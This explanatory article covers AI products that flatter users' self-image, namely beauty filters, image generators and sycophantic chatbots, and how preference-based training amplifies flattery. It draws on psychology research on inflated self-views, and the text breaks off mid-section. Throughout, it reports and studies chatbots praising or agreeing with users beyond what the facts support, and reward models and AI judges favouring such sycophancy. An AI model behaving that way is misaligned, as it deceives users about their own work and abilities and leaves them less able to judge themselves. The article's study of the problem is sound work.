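# AI systems that flatter their users' self-image, and the evidence of harm

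## What it means for a system to flatter a user's self-image

Many consumer AI products can influence a user's self-image, meaning what that person believes about their own looks, abilities and character. Camera and social media apps offer beauty filters, which alter a face or body in a photo or live video to bring it closer to a beauty standard. Image generators make new portraits of a user from a few snapshots. Chatbots comment on users' essays, plans and quarrels, and self-assessment tools grade users' skills or describe their character. Companies tune many of these products towards what users like.

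A system flatters a user's self-image when it gives them a better picture of themselves than the facts support. A selfie app might narrow a woman's nose before she sees the picture, a chatbot might call a student's ordinary essay brilliant, and an online personality quiz might give everyone who finishes it the same result, that they are unusually perceptive. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and psychologists were arguing over inflated self-views long before chatbots.

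### Where flattery begins

A portrayal flatters when it is more favourable than an accurate one would be. Applying that definition requires an outside standard of accuracy, which is easier to find in some cases than in others. An unedited photo can be the standard for the nose, and experienced graders who don't know the writer could provide one for the essay. The quiz is less straightforward because its result, that the person taking it is unusually perceptive, is true of some people but can't be true of everybody. The quiz's makers also chose that result before anyone had answered a question.

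Philosophers have tended to define flattery by its motive. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, describe it as excessive praise by someone who wants to win the other person's favour. On that account software can't flatter, because it wants nothing. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace a chatbot's excessive validation to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices rather than self-interest. The definition used here therefore depends only on the content of the portrayal. But one of Eylon and Heyd's arguments still applies to software, including the quiz. They argue that even a true compliment from a flatterer conveys no knowledge, since the flatterer would have said it whether or not it was true, as long as it was useful.

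*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to praise by scoring how much praise a reply contains and subtracting the amount the situation warrants. The more a user's writing exceeds what one would expect from that user, the more praise is warranted. "Great job" for a simple sum is fair to a five-year-old but excessive to an engineer. The boundary is blurry, though. Two veteran American schoolteachers who labelled replies as excessive or not reached an agreement score of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the researchers was lower, averaging 0.45.

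Kindness differs from flattery. A kind reader of an essay chooses the moment and the tone, and may begin with what works, but doesn't change the verdict. Eylon and Heyd also distinguish flattery from tact, which means leaving some things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment. But leaving things unsaid can also flatter. A student who asks whether an essay is ready to hand in, and hears only about its lively opening, has received a flattering portrayal even if every sentence was true. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. It also calls for a "trusted and firm sounding board" that will disagree with people respectfully.

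Encouragement mostly concerns what a person might do next. "Two more drafts and this could be good" is compatible with a low mark today, and it is flattery only if the forecast is inflated. Sympathy involves no assessment, and Vennemeyer and colleagues don't count sentences like "I understand why you feel that way" as praise. Sycophancy is the usual name for an AI model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts support, but *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviours. A chatbot can, for example, accept a user's wrong answer in chemistry without saying anything about the user.

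Obvious play, such as adding dog ears to a selfie, is not flattery in this sense because users don't take it as a claim about themselves. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026), a review of research on AI-altered self-portrayals, describes a survey in which using appearance-enhancing filters was associated with body dissatisfaction, but using "goofy" filters was not. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, also exempts praise that the user openly asked for, as when someone tells the chatbot to be their "hype person". But a request alone doesn't settle whether something is flattery, because people choose to use beauty filters and the result still looks like a photograph of them.

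### How user satisfaction becomes a training target

A system can learn to flatter users without any engineer intending it. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of a model's answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns from many such picks to score answers, and developers then adjust the first model to produce high-scoring ones. The scores reflect whatever people liked, for good reasons or bad, and that can include flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated replies that affirmed their behaviour about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not.

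The standard link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change how often each one wins.

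The adjustment step has a formula too. Developers want high scores, but they also want the model to stay near its starting point, because the scores become unreliable for outputs unlike those the preference model learned from. So they charge a penalty for moving away, and a number β (beta) sets how heavy it is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the distribution of outputs that strikes the best balance:

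tuned probability of y ∝ original probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When β is small, the penalty is light and the scores dominate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same two steps for image generators.

Suppose that a chatbot can make two comments on the student's essay, one flattering and one plain, and that raters choose the flattering one 65% of the time. Solving the first formula for the gap in scores gives ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Suppose also that the original model produced each comment half the time and that β is 0.2. Tuning multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.62/0.2), or about 22. The odds rise from 1:1 to 22:1, so the tuned chatbot flatters about 96% of the time, although raters chose the flattering comment only 65% of the time.

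If the model starts with a 50/50 split between flattering and non-flattering outputs, its odds of flattering after tuning are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the tuned model reproduces the raters' split, and below 1 it exaggerates the split. The table gives the resulting share of flattering outputs.

| Raters who choose the flattering version | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
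|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 78% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 59% | 59% | 67% | 86% | 97% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 60% | 69% |

The 65% figure is invented, and the measured figures are lower. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far chatbot answers validated the user in three collections of human choices. Ties were the most common result in all three. With ties left out, the preferred answer was the more validating one about 59%, 59% and 52% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win for each side lowers the shares to roughly 55%, 54% and 51%. Much of that validation was deserved. In the one collection with enough cases to check, raters slightly disfavored answers that validated users' unsupported claims about themselves. The preference for flattery may therefore be small, and on some questions it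 may be reversed. The lower rows of the table show why a small preference can still matter.

The calculation also relies on simplifying assumptions. It allows only two outputs that differ in nothing but flattery, whereas real comments also vary in length, detail and correctness, all of which raters weigh. It assumes that every rater has the same fixed taste and that nothing else in training pushes against empty praise. The result also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the same tuning would have raised the rate to 18%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same kind of amplification for agreement with users' false beliefs and names two further idealisations: a preference model that learns from unlimited data, and tuning that reaches the exact optimum.

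Automated ratings can differ from what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with versions rewritten to be more sycophantic. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. Preference models trained on human choices did so at a similar rate, but general-purpose chatbots acting as judges picked it roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore end up with far more flattery than people want.

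Shapira and colleagues also tested real preference models on factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Sampling more answers increased agreement on the prompts where agreement already scored higher and reduced it on the others, so optimisation amplified the existing preference in each case.

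In the essay example, this way of choosing has an even stronger effect. A system that draws five comments and keeps the best-scoring one will show the student flattery unless all five are plain, so the student sees flattery 31 times in 32. A 51% preference for flattery would give the same result as the 65% preference.

The bias may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, partly because that person shares the mistaken belief in the prompt. For example, a user who gives a thumbs-up to praise of their own essay has both written the prompt and judged the answer.

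The student mainly loses information. If one essay in ten is brilliant, and the chatbot calls all of those brilliant along with half of the ordinary ones, an essay that gets this praise has an 18% chance of being brilliant. After tuning, when the chatbot gives the same praise to 96% of ordinary essays, the chance is just over 10%, almost the same as before the student asked.

### The comparison effect and the inflation effect

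Flattery could do harm in two different ways. One is the comparison effect, in which the flattering portrayal becomes the standard and the real self looks worse beside it. The woman with the selfie gets used to the narrower nose and then sees her own in the mirror. Soman and colleagues connect this to self-discrepancy theory, a psychological theory that distress grows with the gap between how people think they are and how they would like to be. Earlier research on idealised images dealt mainly with pictures of other people, whereas a filter makes an ideal from the user's own face, which may make it feel attainable.

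In the inflation effect, the person believes the portrayal. The student concludes that the essay is brilliant, skips the second draft and perhaps applies for a course that is too hard. Du and colleagues call sycophantic AI a "private mirror" that reinforces people's view of themselves with nobody else there to correct it.

The two effects push self-ratings in opposite directions. If the woman rated her looks at 6 out of 10 before she saw the filtered picture, the comparison effect might lower her rating to 5 and the inflation effect might raise it to 7. Later sections therefore test the two effects against each other for faces, writing and self-assessments. If half of a group goes up a point and half goes down a point, the average doesn't change, so a study that reports only the average will seem to show that flattery has no effect. A higher self-rating isn't necessarily an error either,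 because someone who started with too low an opinion of herself may have moved closer to the truth. To demonstrate inflation, a study has to compare the new self-rating with an outside measure, such as a test score or other people's ratings.

Inflation also depends on the user believing the flattery, while comparison may not. A student who knows that the chatbot praises everything has little reason to revise their self-assessment upwards. The woman can know that software narrowed her nose and still like her real one less. Telling users about the alteration might therefore prevent the harm from inflation but not the harm from comparison.

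### What each kind of study can show

The evidence comes mostly from three kinds of study. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who sees the flattering version, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a difference in self-ratings afterwards is an effect of the portrayal. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming chatbot, and those who used the affirming one then rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Such experiments are usually short, though, so they provide little evidence about a year of daily use. A cross-sectional survey questions many people once. It can show how common filters are and whether heavy users are less happy with their looks, but not whether filters made them unhappy, unhappy people reach for filters, or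 something else, such as hours spent on social media, causes both. A panel study questions the same people repeatedly over months or years. It can show which change came first and compare each person with their own past, but an outside event such as a break-up can still cause both changes, and the study will miss an effect that fades within a day. Good experiments on altered self-portrayals are scarce. Soman and colleagues found eight eligible studies from 2021 to 2026 and describe only one of them as a randomised experiment, alongside a report that combined three experiments with a survey.

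## Why people prefer flattering portrayals, and what inflated self-views do to them

A woman who looks at her filtered selfie may see a good likeness rather than a flattering one. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch tested that possibility in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2008), before beauty filters were common on phones. They used morphing software to blend each volunteer's photograph with a very attractive face of the same sex and, separately, with an unattractive one. The blends went up in steps of 10% to half and half, which produced ten altered portraits of each volunteer. Some weeks later, the volunteers tried to pick out the real photograph from the altered ones.

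When Epley and Whitchurch asked volunteers to pick out their own portrait, they tended to choose one that had been altered to look more attractive, though on average only slightly. In another experiment, the researchers hid one version of the volunteer's face among the faces of strangers and timed the search. People found themselves faster when their face had been beautified. Quick recognition is hard to fake, whereas someone choosing a portrait has time to pick a prettier one out of vanity. The bias was also stronger in people who scored high on indirect measures of self-worth, which record how readily people associate themselves with good things, but it had no such link with the self-worth people reported in questionnaires. Epley and Whitchurch took this as a sign that the bias is largely automatic.

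The volunteers also tried to recognise a friend and somebody they barely knew. They beautified the friend too, but not the near-stranger. This helps to rule out the explanation that attractive faces look more familiar than plain ones, which would have caused the same mistake about everybody. But the bias can't be purely self-love, since it extends to friends. People may remember anyone they like as better looking than that person is.

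The experiments were small, and seeing several versions of their own face may change how people remember it. But the results matter for how companies tune image generators. If people sincerely mistake a beautified face for their own, then when a company asks users which portrait looks most like them, they will choose beautified ones, even if they only want a likeness. An unedited photograph might disappoint the same users even if they have never tried a filter.

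### Better than average

Most people also tend to rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits, a similar bias known as the better-than-average effect. In the 1970s the organisers of the SAT, an American college entrance test, asked about a million test takers how they compared with others. Of these, 60% placed themselves above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others.

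Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 people. The average self-rating was 0.78 standard deviations above the point representing the average person (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their mean. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above average.

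Many of those people are right. The effect shows that a group overrates itself as a whole, but not which members do. It doesn't seem to be mere boasting, since people will bet money on outperforming others, and paying them for unbiased estimates doesn't remove the bias. Zell and colleagues checked whether journals' preference for striking results had inflated the figure. Under the harshest assumption they tried, the overall effect fell to 0.50. For abilities alone it fell from 0.51 to 0.09, so the evidence is much firmer for personality traits, where the effect was 0.89.

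That difference makes sense if people interpret vague traits in their own favour. Someone who remembers birthdays and someone who gives blunt advice can both call themselves good friends, but a maths test leaves less room for interpretation. Difficulty also matters. In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, people rated themselves 1.10 standard deviations above average on the easy ones and 0.52 below average on the hard ones. The usual explanation is that people think about their own clumsiness at juggling or programming and forget that almost everyone else is clumsy too. Praising a beginner's first program might therefore correct an opinion that was too low, whereas praising their kindness probably adds to one that is already generous. Sycophantic chatbots can raise better-than-average ratings further.

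The effect also varies with what a culture values. In studies that tested both groups, it was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians. But the effect did not differ reliably between the groups on traits such as loyalty and cooperativeness.

### When praise doesn't fit

Self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann developed in the 1980s, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they think badly of themselves. A stable self-view makes the world predictable, and people find it unsettling to be misread, even favorably. In a 1992 study of married couples, Swann and colleagues found that people with a poor opinion of themselves were more committed to the marriage if their spouse shared that opinion than if their spouse admired them.

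People can enjoy praise they don't believe. In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987), Swann and colleagues gave people favourable or unfavourable feedback about the impression they had made. People with a low opinion of their social abilities felt better after the favourable feedback but judged the unfavourable feedback to be more accurate. Similarly, a student who thinks she can't write might enjoy a chatbot calling her writing "brilliant" without believing it. If she then clicks the thumbs-up, her rating may reflect her enjoyment but not her doubt.

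For most people the two theories predict the same behaviour, because most people already think well of themselves. In one experiment that Zell and colleagues discuss, participants who received bad news about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than participants who received no news. They may have been protecting their pride or restoring their earlier view of themselves. Epley and Whitchurch's results are ambiguous in the same way. If a man pictures his face as slightly more handsome than it is, choosing a slightly more handsome portrait both flatters him and confirms what he believed.

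The theories make different predictions about people with a poor self-image, whom a product designer might most hope to cheer up. If Swann is right, flattery will please these people but won't change their minds about themselves much, and it should inflate their self-views less than those of people who already agree with the praise.

### The dispute over positive illusions

In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) proposed that overly positive beliefs help people to be happy, care about others and work productively, partly because someone who expects to succeed tries harder and for longer. This contradicted many prominent theorists of mental health, who for much of the twentieth century had treated accurate perception as part of being well. The paper collected evidence that ordinary people hold three "positive illusions": overly favourable views of themselves, an exaggerated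 sense of control, and unrealistic optimism about the future. People who were mildly depressed or had low self-esteem seemed more balanced.

As Taylor et al. (2003) recount, the case for calling these self-views illusions rested on the fact that not everyone can be better than everyone else. That reasoning holds for a group, but it doesn't identify which members have illusions. A happy woman who rates herself a superb manager may actually be one. To learn whether mistaken self-views are good for people, researchers need to compare each person's self-view with an outside criterion.

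Randall Colvin and Jack Block criticized the theory in 1994, and Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994) that the critics had misunderstood and misapplied the model. For *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality* (1995), Colvin, Block and David Funder compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by trained examiners or friends, and counted as self-enhancers those who described themselves more favorably. In two of the three studies, which followed young adults over five years, self-enhancers had poorer social skills and more psychological problems, whether these were assessed five years before or after their self-enhancement was measured. In the third study, independent judges watched people in conversation and saw self-enhancers behave in ways likely to put others off.

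In 1996, Miron Zuckerman and Raymond Knee pointed out that the 1995 paper's method also had a flaw. Suppose that two men both rate their warmth at 7 out of 10. Observers give one of them 7 and the other, whom they don't much like, 4. Subtracting the observers' rating from his own makes the second man a self-enhancer by three points. The same observers probably also describe him as badly adjusted, because people who dislike someone tend to rate him low on everything. Self-enhancement will then appear to be linked to maladjustment even if the man's high opinion of himself did him no harm.

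Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer suggested in 2001 that both sides might be right, but over different time spans. According to Science News' *Self-illusions come back to bite students*, they first studied 360 students who worked in five-person teams on a group decision. Those who overrated their own performance were in a better mood. Robins and Beer then followed 508 students through college, comparing the students' beliefs about their academic ability with their earlier grades and test scores. Students who overestimated themselves started out happier and with higher self-esteem. Over the following years, their happiness and self-esteem declined relative to other students', and they lost interest in their studies. They also didn't get better grades or graduate more often, although Taylor and Brown's theory suggests they would. Robins suggested that such students work at something as long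 as it doesn't threaten their self-view, and disengage when they fall short.

Part of that decline may occur simply because people who begin with unusually high self-esteem have more room to fall. In a follow-up, *Positive illusions in the academic context*, Chung, Schriber and Robins tracked 264 students over four years of college using two kinds of measure, one based on comparison with the average student and the other on test scores and grades. Self-enhancement rose or fell depending on which of these reasonable measures was used, so claims about how inflated self-views affect students over time need some caution.

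### The person's own wellbeing and other people's opinion

By the 2010s there were hundreds of studies, and both sides could cite plenty of them. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) combined 299 samples with about 127,000 people. They separated how people feel from how others see them, two outcomes that the dispute had often mixed together. They also set aside the few studies with the subtraction flaw. Those studies showed self-enhancers doing worse, with correlations of around −0.2, while the rest mostly did not.

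A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. The table's figure for later wellbeing is a regression coefficient on a similar scale.

| What self-enhancement was related to | Strength | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Own wellbeing, self-reported | 0.18 | 237 |
| Own wellbeing, as judged by others | 0.12 | 29 |
| Later wellbeing, allowing for wellbeing at the start | 0.14 | 10 |
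| Favourable ratings from people who had just met them | 0.11 | 22 |
| Favourable ratings from people who already knew them | −0.04 | 30 |

People who self-enhanced felt somewhat better. The correlation was small, at 0.18, and accounted for about 3% of the variation in wellbeing between people, but it held for men and women, younger and older adults, and people in the United States and East Asia. It also held in samples of people who were seriously ill or had lived through other very stressful events.

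People who overrate their abilities may also overrate their happiness. This is the main criticism of the field on the blog Replication Index, which points out that most studies of the benefits of positive illusions relied on people's ratings of their own wellbeing. Dufner and colleagues partly address this problem with reports from other people, including six studies in which mental health experts judged participants' wellbeing. In those studies, which covered only 681 people, the correlation between overrating oneself and wellbeing was 0.25.

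In the ten longitudinal studies, self-enhancers' wellbeing later improved slightly, on average, relative to others'. This is evidence against the idea that the benefits always turn into costs. But the studies covered only 1,432 people in total, so what Robins and Beer found in their students could still be typical of places like college, where grades keep contradicting an inflated view.

Self-enhancers make a slightly better first impression on others, perhaps because confidence looks like competence. Among people who already know them, the advantage is gone, although acquaintances don't clearly dislike them either. Even this early advantage is uncertain. When Dufner and colleagues corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished, the correlation dropped to 0.05, which is compatible with no effect. Impressions also depend on which traits people overrate. Those with inflated views of their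 competence and assertiveness struck others as more capable (0.21) but less warm (−0.10).

Most samples were made up of students, and the review excluded anyone under 18 and all clinical samples. It therefore has no evidence on young teenagers who use selfie apps or on people with body dysmorphic disorder, a psychiatric condition in which people have a distressing preoccupation with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice.

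### Is it the error that helps, or the good opinion?

Most of the measures in that review, such as narcissism questionnaires and ratings of oneself against the average person, didn't use an outside criterion. Dufner and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 25 results that did use an outside criterion, found a correlation of 0.20, and concluded that self-enhancement was responsible, not real ability. Another possible explanation is that a high opinion of oneself feels good whether or not it is accurate.

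Dufner was also among the researchers who worked out how to test this. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, introduced the method, and Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test*, set out its logic. The researcher fits one equation to the data:

outcome = b0 + b1 × (self-rating) + b2 × (criterion)

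For example, the outcome might be happiness, the self-rating might be a person's estimate of their own reasoning ability, and the criterion might be a test score on the same scale. Then b1 is the expected change in happiness when the self-rating goes up by a point and the test score stays the same, and b2 is the expected change when the test score goes up by a point and the self-rating stays the same. If overestimating oneself is associated with greater happiness, both conditions must hold: b1 is positive and b2 is negative.

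The second condition is less intuitive. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their reasoning at 7, but the test gives Ana 7 and Ben 5. Ana is accurate, and Ben overrates himself by two points. Because their self-ratings are identical, any difference in their predicted happiness comes from b2, not b1. The table uses invented coefficients, with b0 set at 2.

| b1 | b2 | Ana (7, accurate) | Ben (5, inflated) | Interpretation |
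|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | Overestimation goes with happiness |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | A high self-rating goes with happiness, accurate or not |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.25 | 6.75 | A high self-rating and real ability both do |

Being wrong makes Ben happier only in the first row. In the second, his error has no effect on his happiness, and he is exactly as happy as someone who deserves a 7.

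Comparing Ben with Carla, who scores 5 on the test and rates herself 5, shows why b1 matters too. Ben has the same ability but rates himself higher, so if overestimation helps, he should be happier than Carla, which requires a positive b1. If b1 were zero and b2 negative, low scorers would be happier whatever they thought of themselves, and the finding would be about ability.

Older methods couldn't make these distinctions. Suppose that happiness depends only on the self-rating, with a correlation of 0.30, and not on whether the rating is accurate. Zell and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and their measured performance. If self-ratings and test scores are equally spread out, a researcher who subtracts the test score from the self-rating and correlates the result with happiness will get about 0.18. Bias has no effect in this example,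 but the result looks like a benefit of bias and is about the size of the correlation in the big review. The more refined method, which removes from the self-rating whatever the test score predicts, does no better, giving a correlation of about 0.29.

Joachim Krueger and colleagues objected to the test in 2017, arguing that the difference between b1 and b2 still mostly reflects the self-rating. Humberg and colleagues agreed, but replied that their test requires both conditions and doesn't rely on that difference. Klaus Fiedler argued in 2021 that the method misleads when there is a "suppressor effect". For example, test scores that have no relation to happiness on their own might still receive a negative b2 simply because they are correlated with self-ratings. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues rejected this criticism too, in *The true role that suppressor effects play in condition-based regression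 analysis*. They seem to be right about the test's purpose, which is to detect whether, among people with equal self-ratings, those who scored lower are happier. That pattern is present in such data, though the test can't reveal what produced it.

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) directly compared six hypotheses in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, using data from five studies with related methods and 2,823 people. The data included self-ratings and test scores for reasoning and vocabulary, and six measures of how well people were doing personally and socially. A favourable self-view, accurate or not, was the best predictor of most of these measures. Overestimation had a few specific effects of its own. The evidence generally went against both the idea that accuracy is best and the "optimal margin", the popular notion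 that it is healthy to think slightly too well of oneself.

Joyce He and Stéphane Côté of the University of Toronto got a similar result the same year. According to The Varsity's *Self-insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019), they tested five competing views, including the case for accuracy and the case for an optimal margin of illusion, and their results didn't support the existing theories. Either study gives little support to a company that defends mild flattery as a healthy dose of illusion.

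An influential 2003 review concluded that high self-esteem has few benefits beyond its link with happiness. Orth and Robins (2022), drawing on two more decades of longitudinal research, found modest benefits for relationships, school, work and health. Self-esteem is a good opinion of oneself, and that opinion can be accurate. If the good opinion is what helps, people can get the benefit from praise they have earned.

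### From inflated self-views to flattery

All this research concerns the opinions people already hold of themselves, whereas flattery is something done to them. People may think well of themselves because their parents were affectionate, their work goes well, or they have a cheerful temperament, and any of these could also make them happy. Raising an unhappy person's opinion of themselves wouldn't give them affectionate parents or success at work. The regression test has the same problem. It can show that happiness is associated with the self-rating and not with the error, but happiness may have raised the self-rating.

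The studies also measure opinions people actually hold, and Swann's work suggests that the users who would gain most from a compliment may be the least likely to believe it.

A treatment based on a correlation can backfire, as one field experiment shows. *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students*, by Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues, studied students who were doing poorly in a psychology class. Every week the students received review questions by e-mail. Some, chosen at random, also got a message encouraging them to keep up their sense of self-worth, while others got one urging them to take control of their results. The researchers expected both messages to help, but the weakest students did worse when they received the self-worth messages. The experiment covered only one class, and it didn't test inflated praise, because the e-mails didn't tell anyone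 that bad work was good. It is still closer to such a test than the correlational studies are, because the boost came from outside and was assigned at random.

Taylor and Brown argued in 1988 that positive illusions survive partly because the social world already filters what people hear about themselves. Friends keep quiet about a dull speech, for example, and acquaintances compliment a haircut. Zell and colleagues also note that people receive mostly positive feedback throughout life. A flattering chatbot is therefore not an entirely new kind of influence. But the people in these studies also faced exams, rejections and occasional blunt criticism, so none of the studies can show what happens to someone who hears mostly from a system that never disagrees.

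The dispute also concerns the inflation effect almost entirely. If the comparison effect makes the woman with the filtered selfie like her own face less, she has lost some of the good opinion of herself that seems to go with wellbeing, rather than gained a positive illusion. The evidence in favour of positive self-views then counts against the filter.

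## How filters and image generators come to beautify faces

The designer of a conventional beauty filter decides in advance how it will change a face, such as how much it will narrow the nose. Image generators usually have no such setting. They tend to make good-looking faces because of their training images and people's choices between pictures.

### The steps of a beauty filter

A conventional filter first uses a small neural network to find each face in the picture and draw a box around it. A second network then places landmarks inside the box, which are numbered points at fixed places such as the corners of the eyes, the edge of the lips and the tip of the nose. A common older scheme uses 68 landmarks, and Google's MediaPipe software uses 468. Joining neighbouring points gives a mesh of triangles that covers the face.

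The filter then moves some of the points. If a nose is 40 pixels wide, shifting the points at each nostril inwards by 3 pixels makes it 34 pixels wide, or 15% narrower. The skin between the points has to follow, so the filter treats each position inside a triangle as a weighted average of the three corners:

position = a × corner 1 + b × corner 2 + c × corner 3, where a + b + c = 1

The filter keeps the weights and applies them to the moved corners of the mesh, so the skin stretches or shrinks smoothly with it. The same operation on other points enlarges the eyes, fills out the lips and slims the jaw.

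Next comes the skin. An ordinary blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which would remove eyelashes along with pimples. Filters therefore tend to use a blur that spares edges. A well-known one, the bilateral filter, gives each neighbour this weight in the average:

weight = exp(−distance² / 2s²) × exp(−difference² / 2t²)

Here "distance" is how far away the neighbour is, "difference" is how much its brightness differs, and s and t set how quickly the weight falls. If t is 20 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the second factor is 0.97 for a neighbour that differs by 5, 0.61 for one that differs by 20, as a faint blemish might, and 0.00004 for an eyebrow hair that differs by 90. The filter therefore blends the blemish into the cheek but keeps the eyebrow sharp.

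The filter usually adds colour last, laying partly transparent tints over areas of the mesh to whiten teeth, redden lips or brighten the skin under the eyes. Some filters also make the skin of the whole face look lighter. In live video, the phone repeats these steps for every frame, often 30 times a second. If a hand covers the mouth, the landmarks can jump, shifting the lip colour off the lips.

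TikTok's Bold Glamour, which became popular in early 2023, stayed in place even when users waved their hands in front of their faces. TikTok didn't explain the method at the time, but outside developers inferred that a neural network was redrawing the face in each frame. One common way to train such a network is to pair it with a second one. The first learns to turn ordinary faces into glamorous ones that the second can't distinguish from real glamorous photographs, while extra penalties keep the person recognisable. The example photographs, rather than a preset such as a 15% narrower nose, determine how each face changes, so whoever picks them also picks the beauty standard, perhaps without meaning to. Users also no longer see glitches such as sliding lipstick, which used to remind them that software was at work.

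Some phone cameras have retouched selfies without the owner choosing a filter. Google announced in 2020 that face retouching would be off by default on its new Pixel phones.

Filters also make people look more alike. *OpenFilter* (2022) reports a test of eight Instagram beauty filters on FairFace, a collection of face photographs diverse in race, age and gender. Software measured how much pairs of faces differed. On average, the filtered faces differed less from each other than the originals did, even though the comparison included faces altered by different filters.

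### One filter on 462 faces

*What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more attractive a popular filter makes people look to others. The researchers took 462 portraits of people of varied age, gender and ethnicity from two research collections and ran them through a selfie app with over 500 million downloads. The filter altered the skin, eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. Then 2,748 people rated ten faces each, half of them filtered. The raters didn't know this, and nobody saw both versions of the same person.

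The filter raised attractiveness scores by a median of one point on a seven-point scale. No face scored lower with the filter, and only 18 scored the same. About 17% of the original faces scored 5 or higher, compared with about 75% of the filtered ones.

Faces with lower initial ratings gained more from the filter. Part of this pattern is probably due to the measurement, because a face that already scores 6 has little room to rise, and a face that scored low partly by chance will tend to score higher with new raters. Middle-aged faces gained 1.57 points on average and young ones 1.18. Women's faces gained 1.53 and men's 1.34. Gulati and colleagues found no significant difference in attractiveness between ethnic groups, with or without the filter, though more than four in five of their raters were white.

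The raters also judged people to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy in the filtered photos. This is the halo effect, the tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities. Based on the lines the researchers fitted to their data, a face of average attractiveness would score about 4.3 for intelligence before filtering and about 4.7 after.

The gain in perceived intelligence depended on gender. Both men and women rated women's faces as more attractive but less intelligent than men's, and the filter widened the intelligence gap, especially among male raters. Gulati and colleagues also conclude that men saw women as less intelligent after filtering than before. The evidence for this is weaker, because they rescaled the filtered and unfiltered ratings separately and acknowledge that the two scales can't be compared directly. A safer reading is that women's intelligence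 ratings fell relative to men's after filtering.

### Pretty faces and preference models

Many companies tune image generators with preference models, which are trained on people's choices between pictures. If those people pick the prettier face instead of the better picture, the model will reward prettiness. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) looks for this bias in people, preference models and generators.

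Researchers asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Some ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive they found each face, from 0 to 100.

The main test used only the two real photographs in each set. Neither had been through a generator, so participants judging fidelity had little reason to favour the more attractive person. They still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both for fidelity (p = 0.0018) and for aesthetics (p = 0.0006). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no bias. The bias was larger when the question asked about aesthetics (p = 0.028).

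The evidence that the bias exists is fairly good, but the evidence that wording changes it is weaker because the 47 participants were split between two instructions. They also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, and ranking a face first may have made it look better to them.

Such a bias could affect the public leaderboards on which companies compare their generators. On LMArena, for example, visitors choose between pictures from two models, and the site turns their choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model that is D points ahead should win this share of comparisons:

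expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

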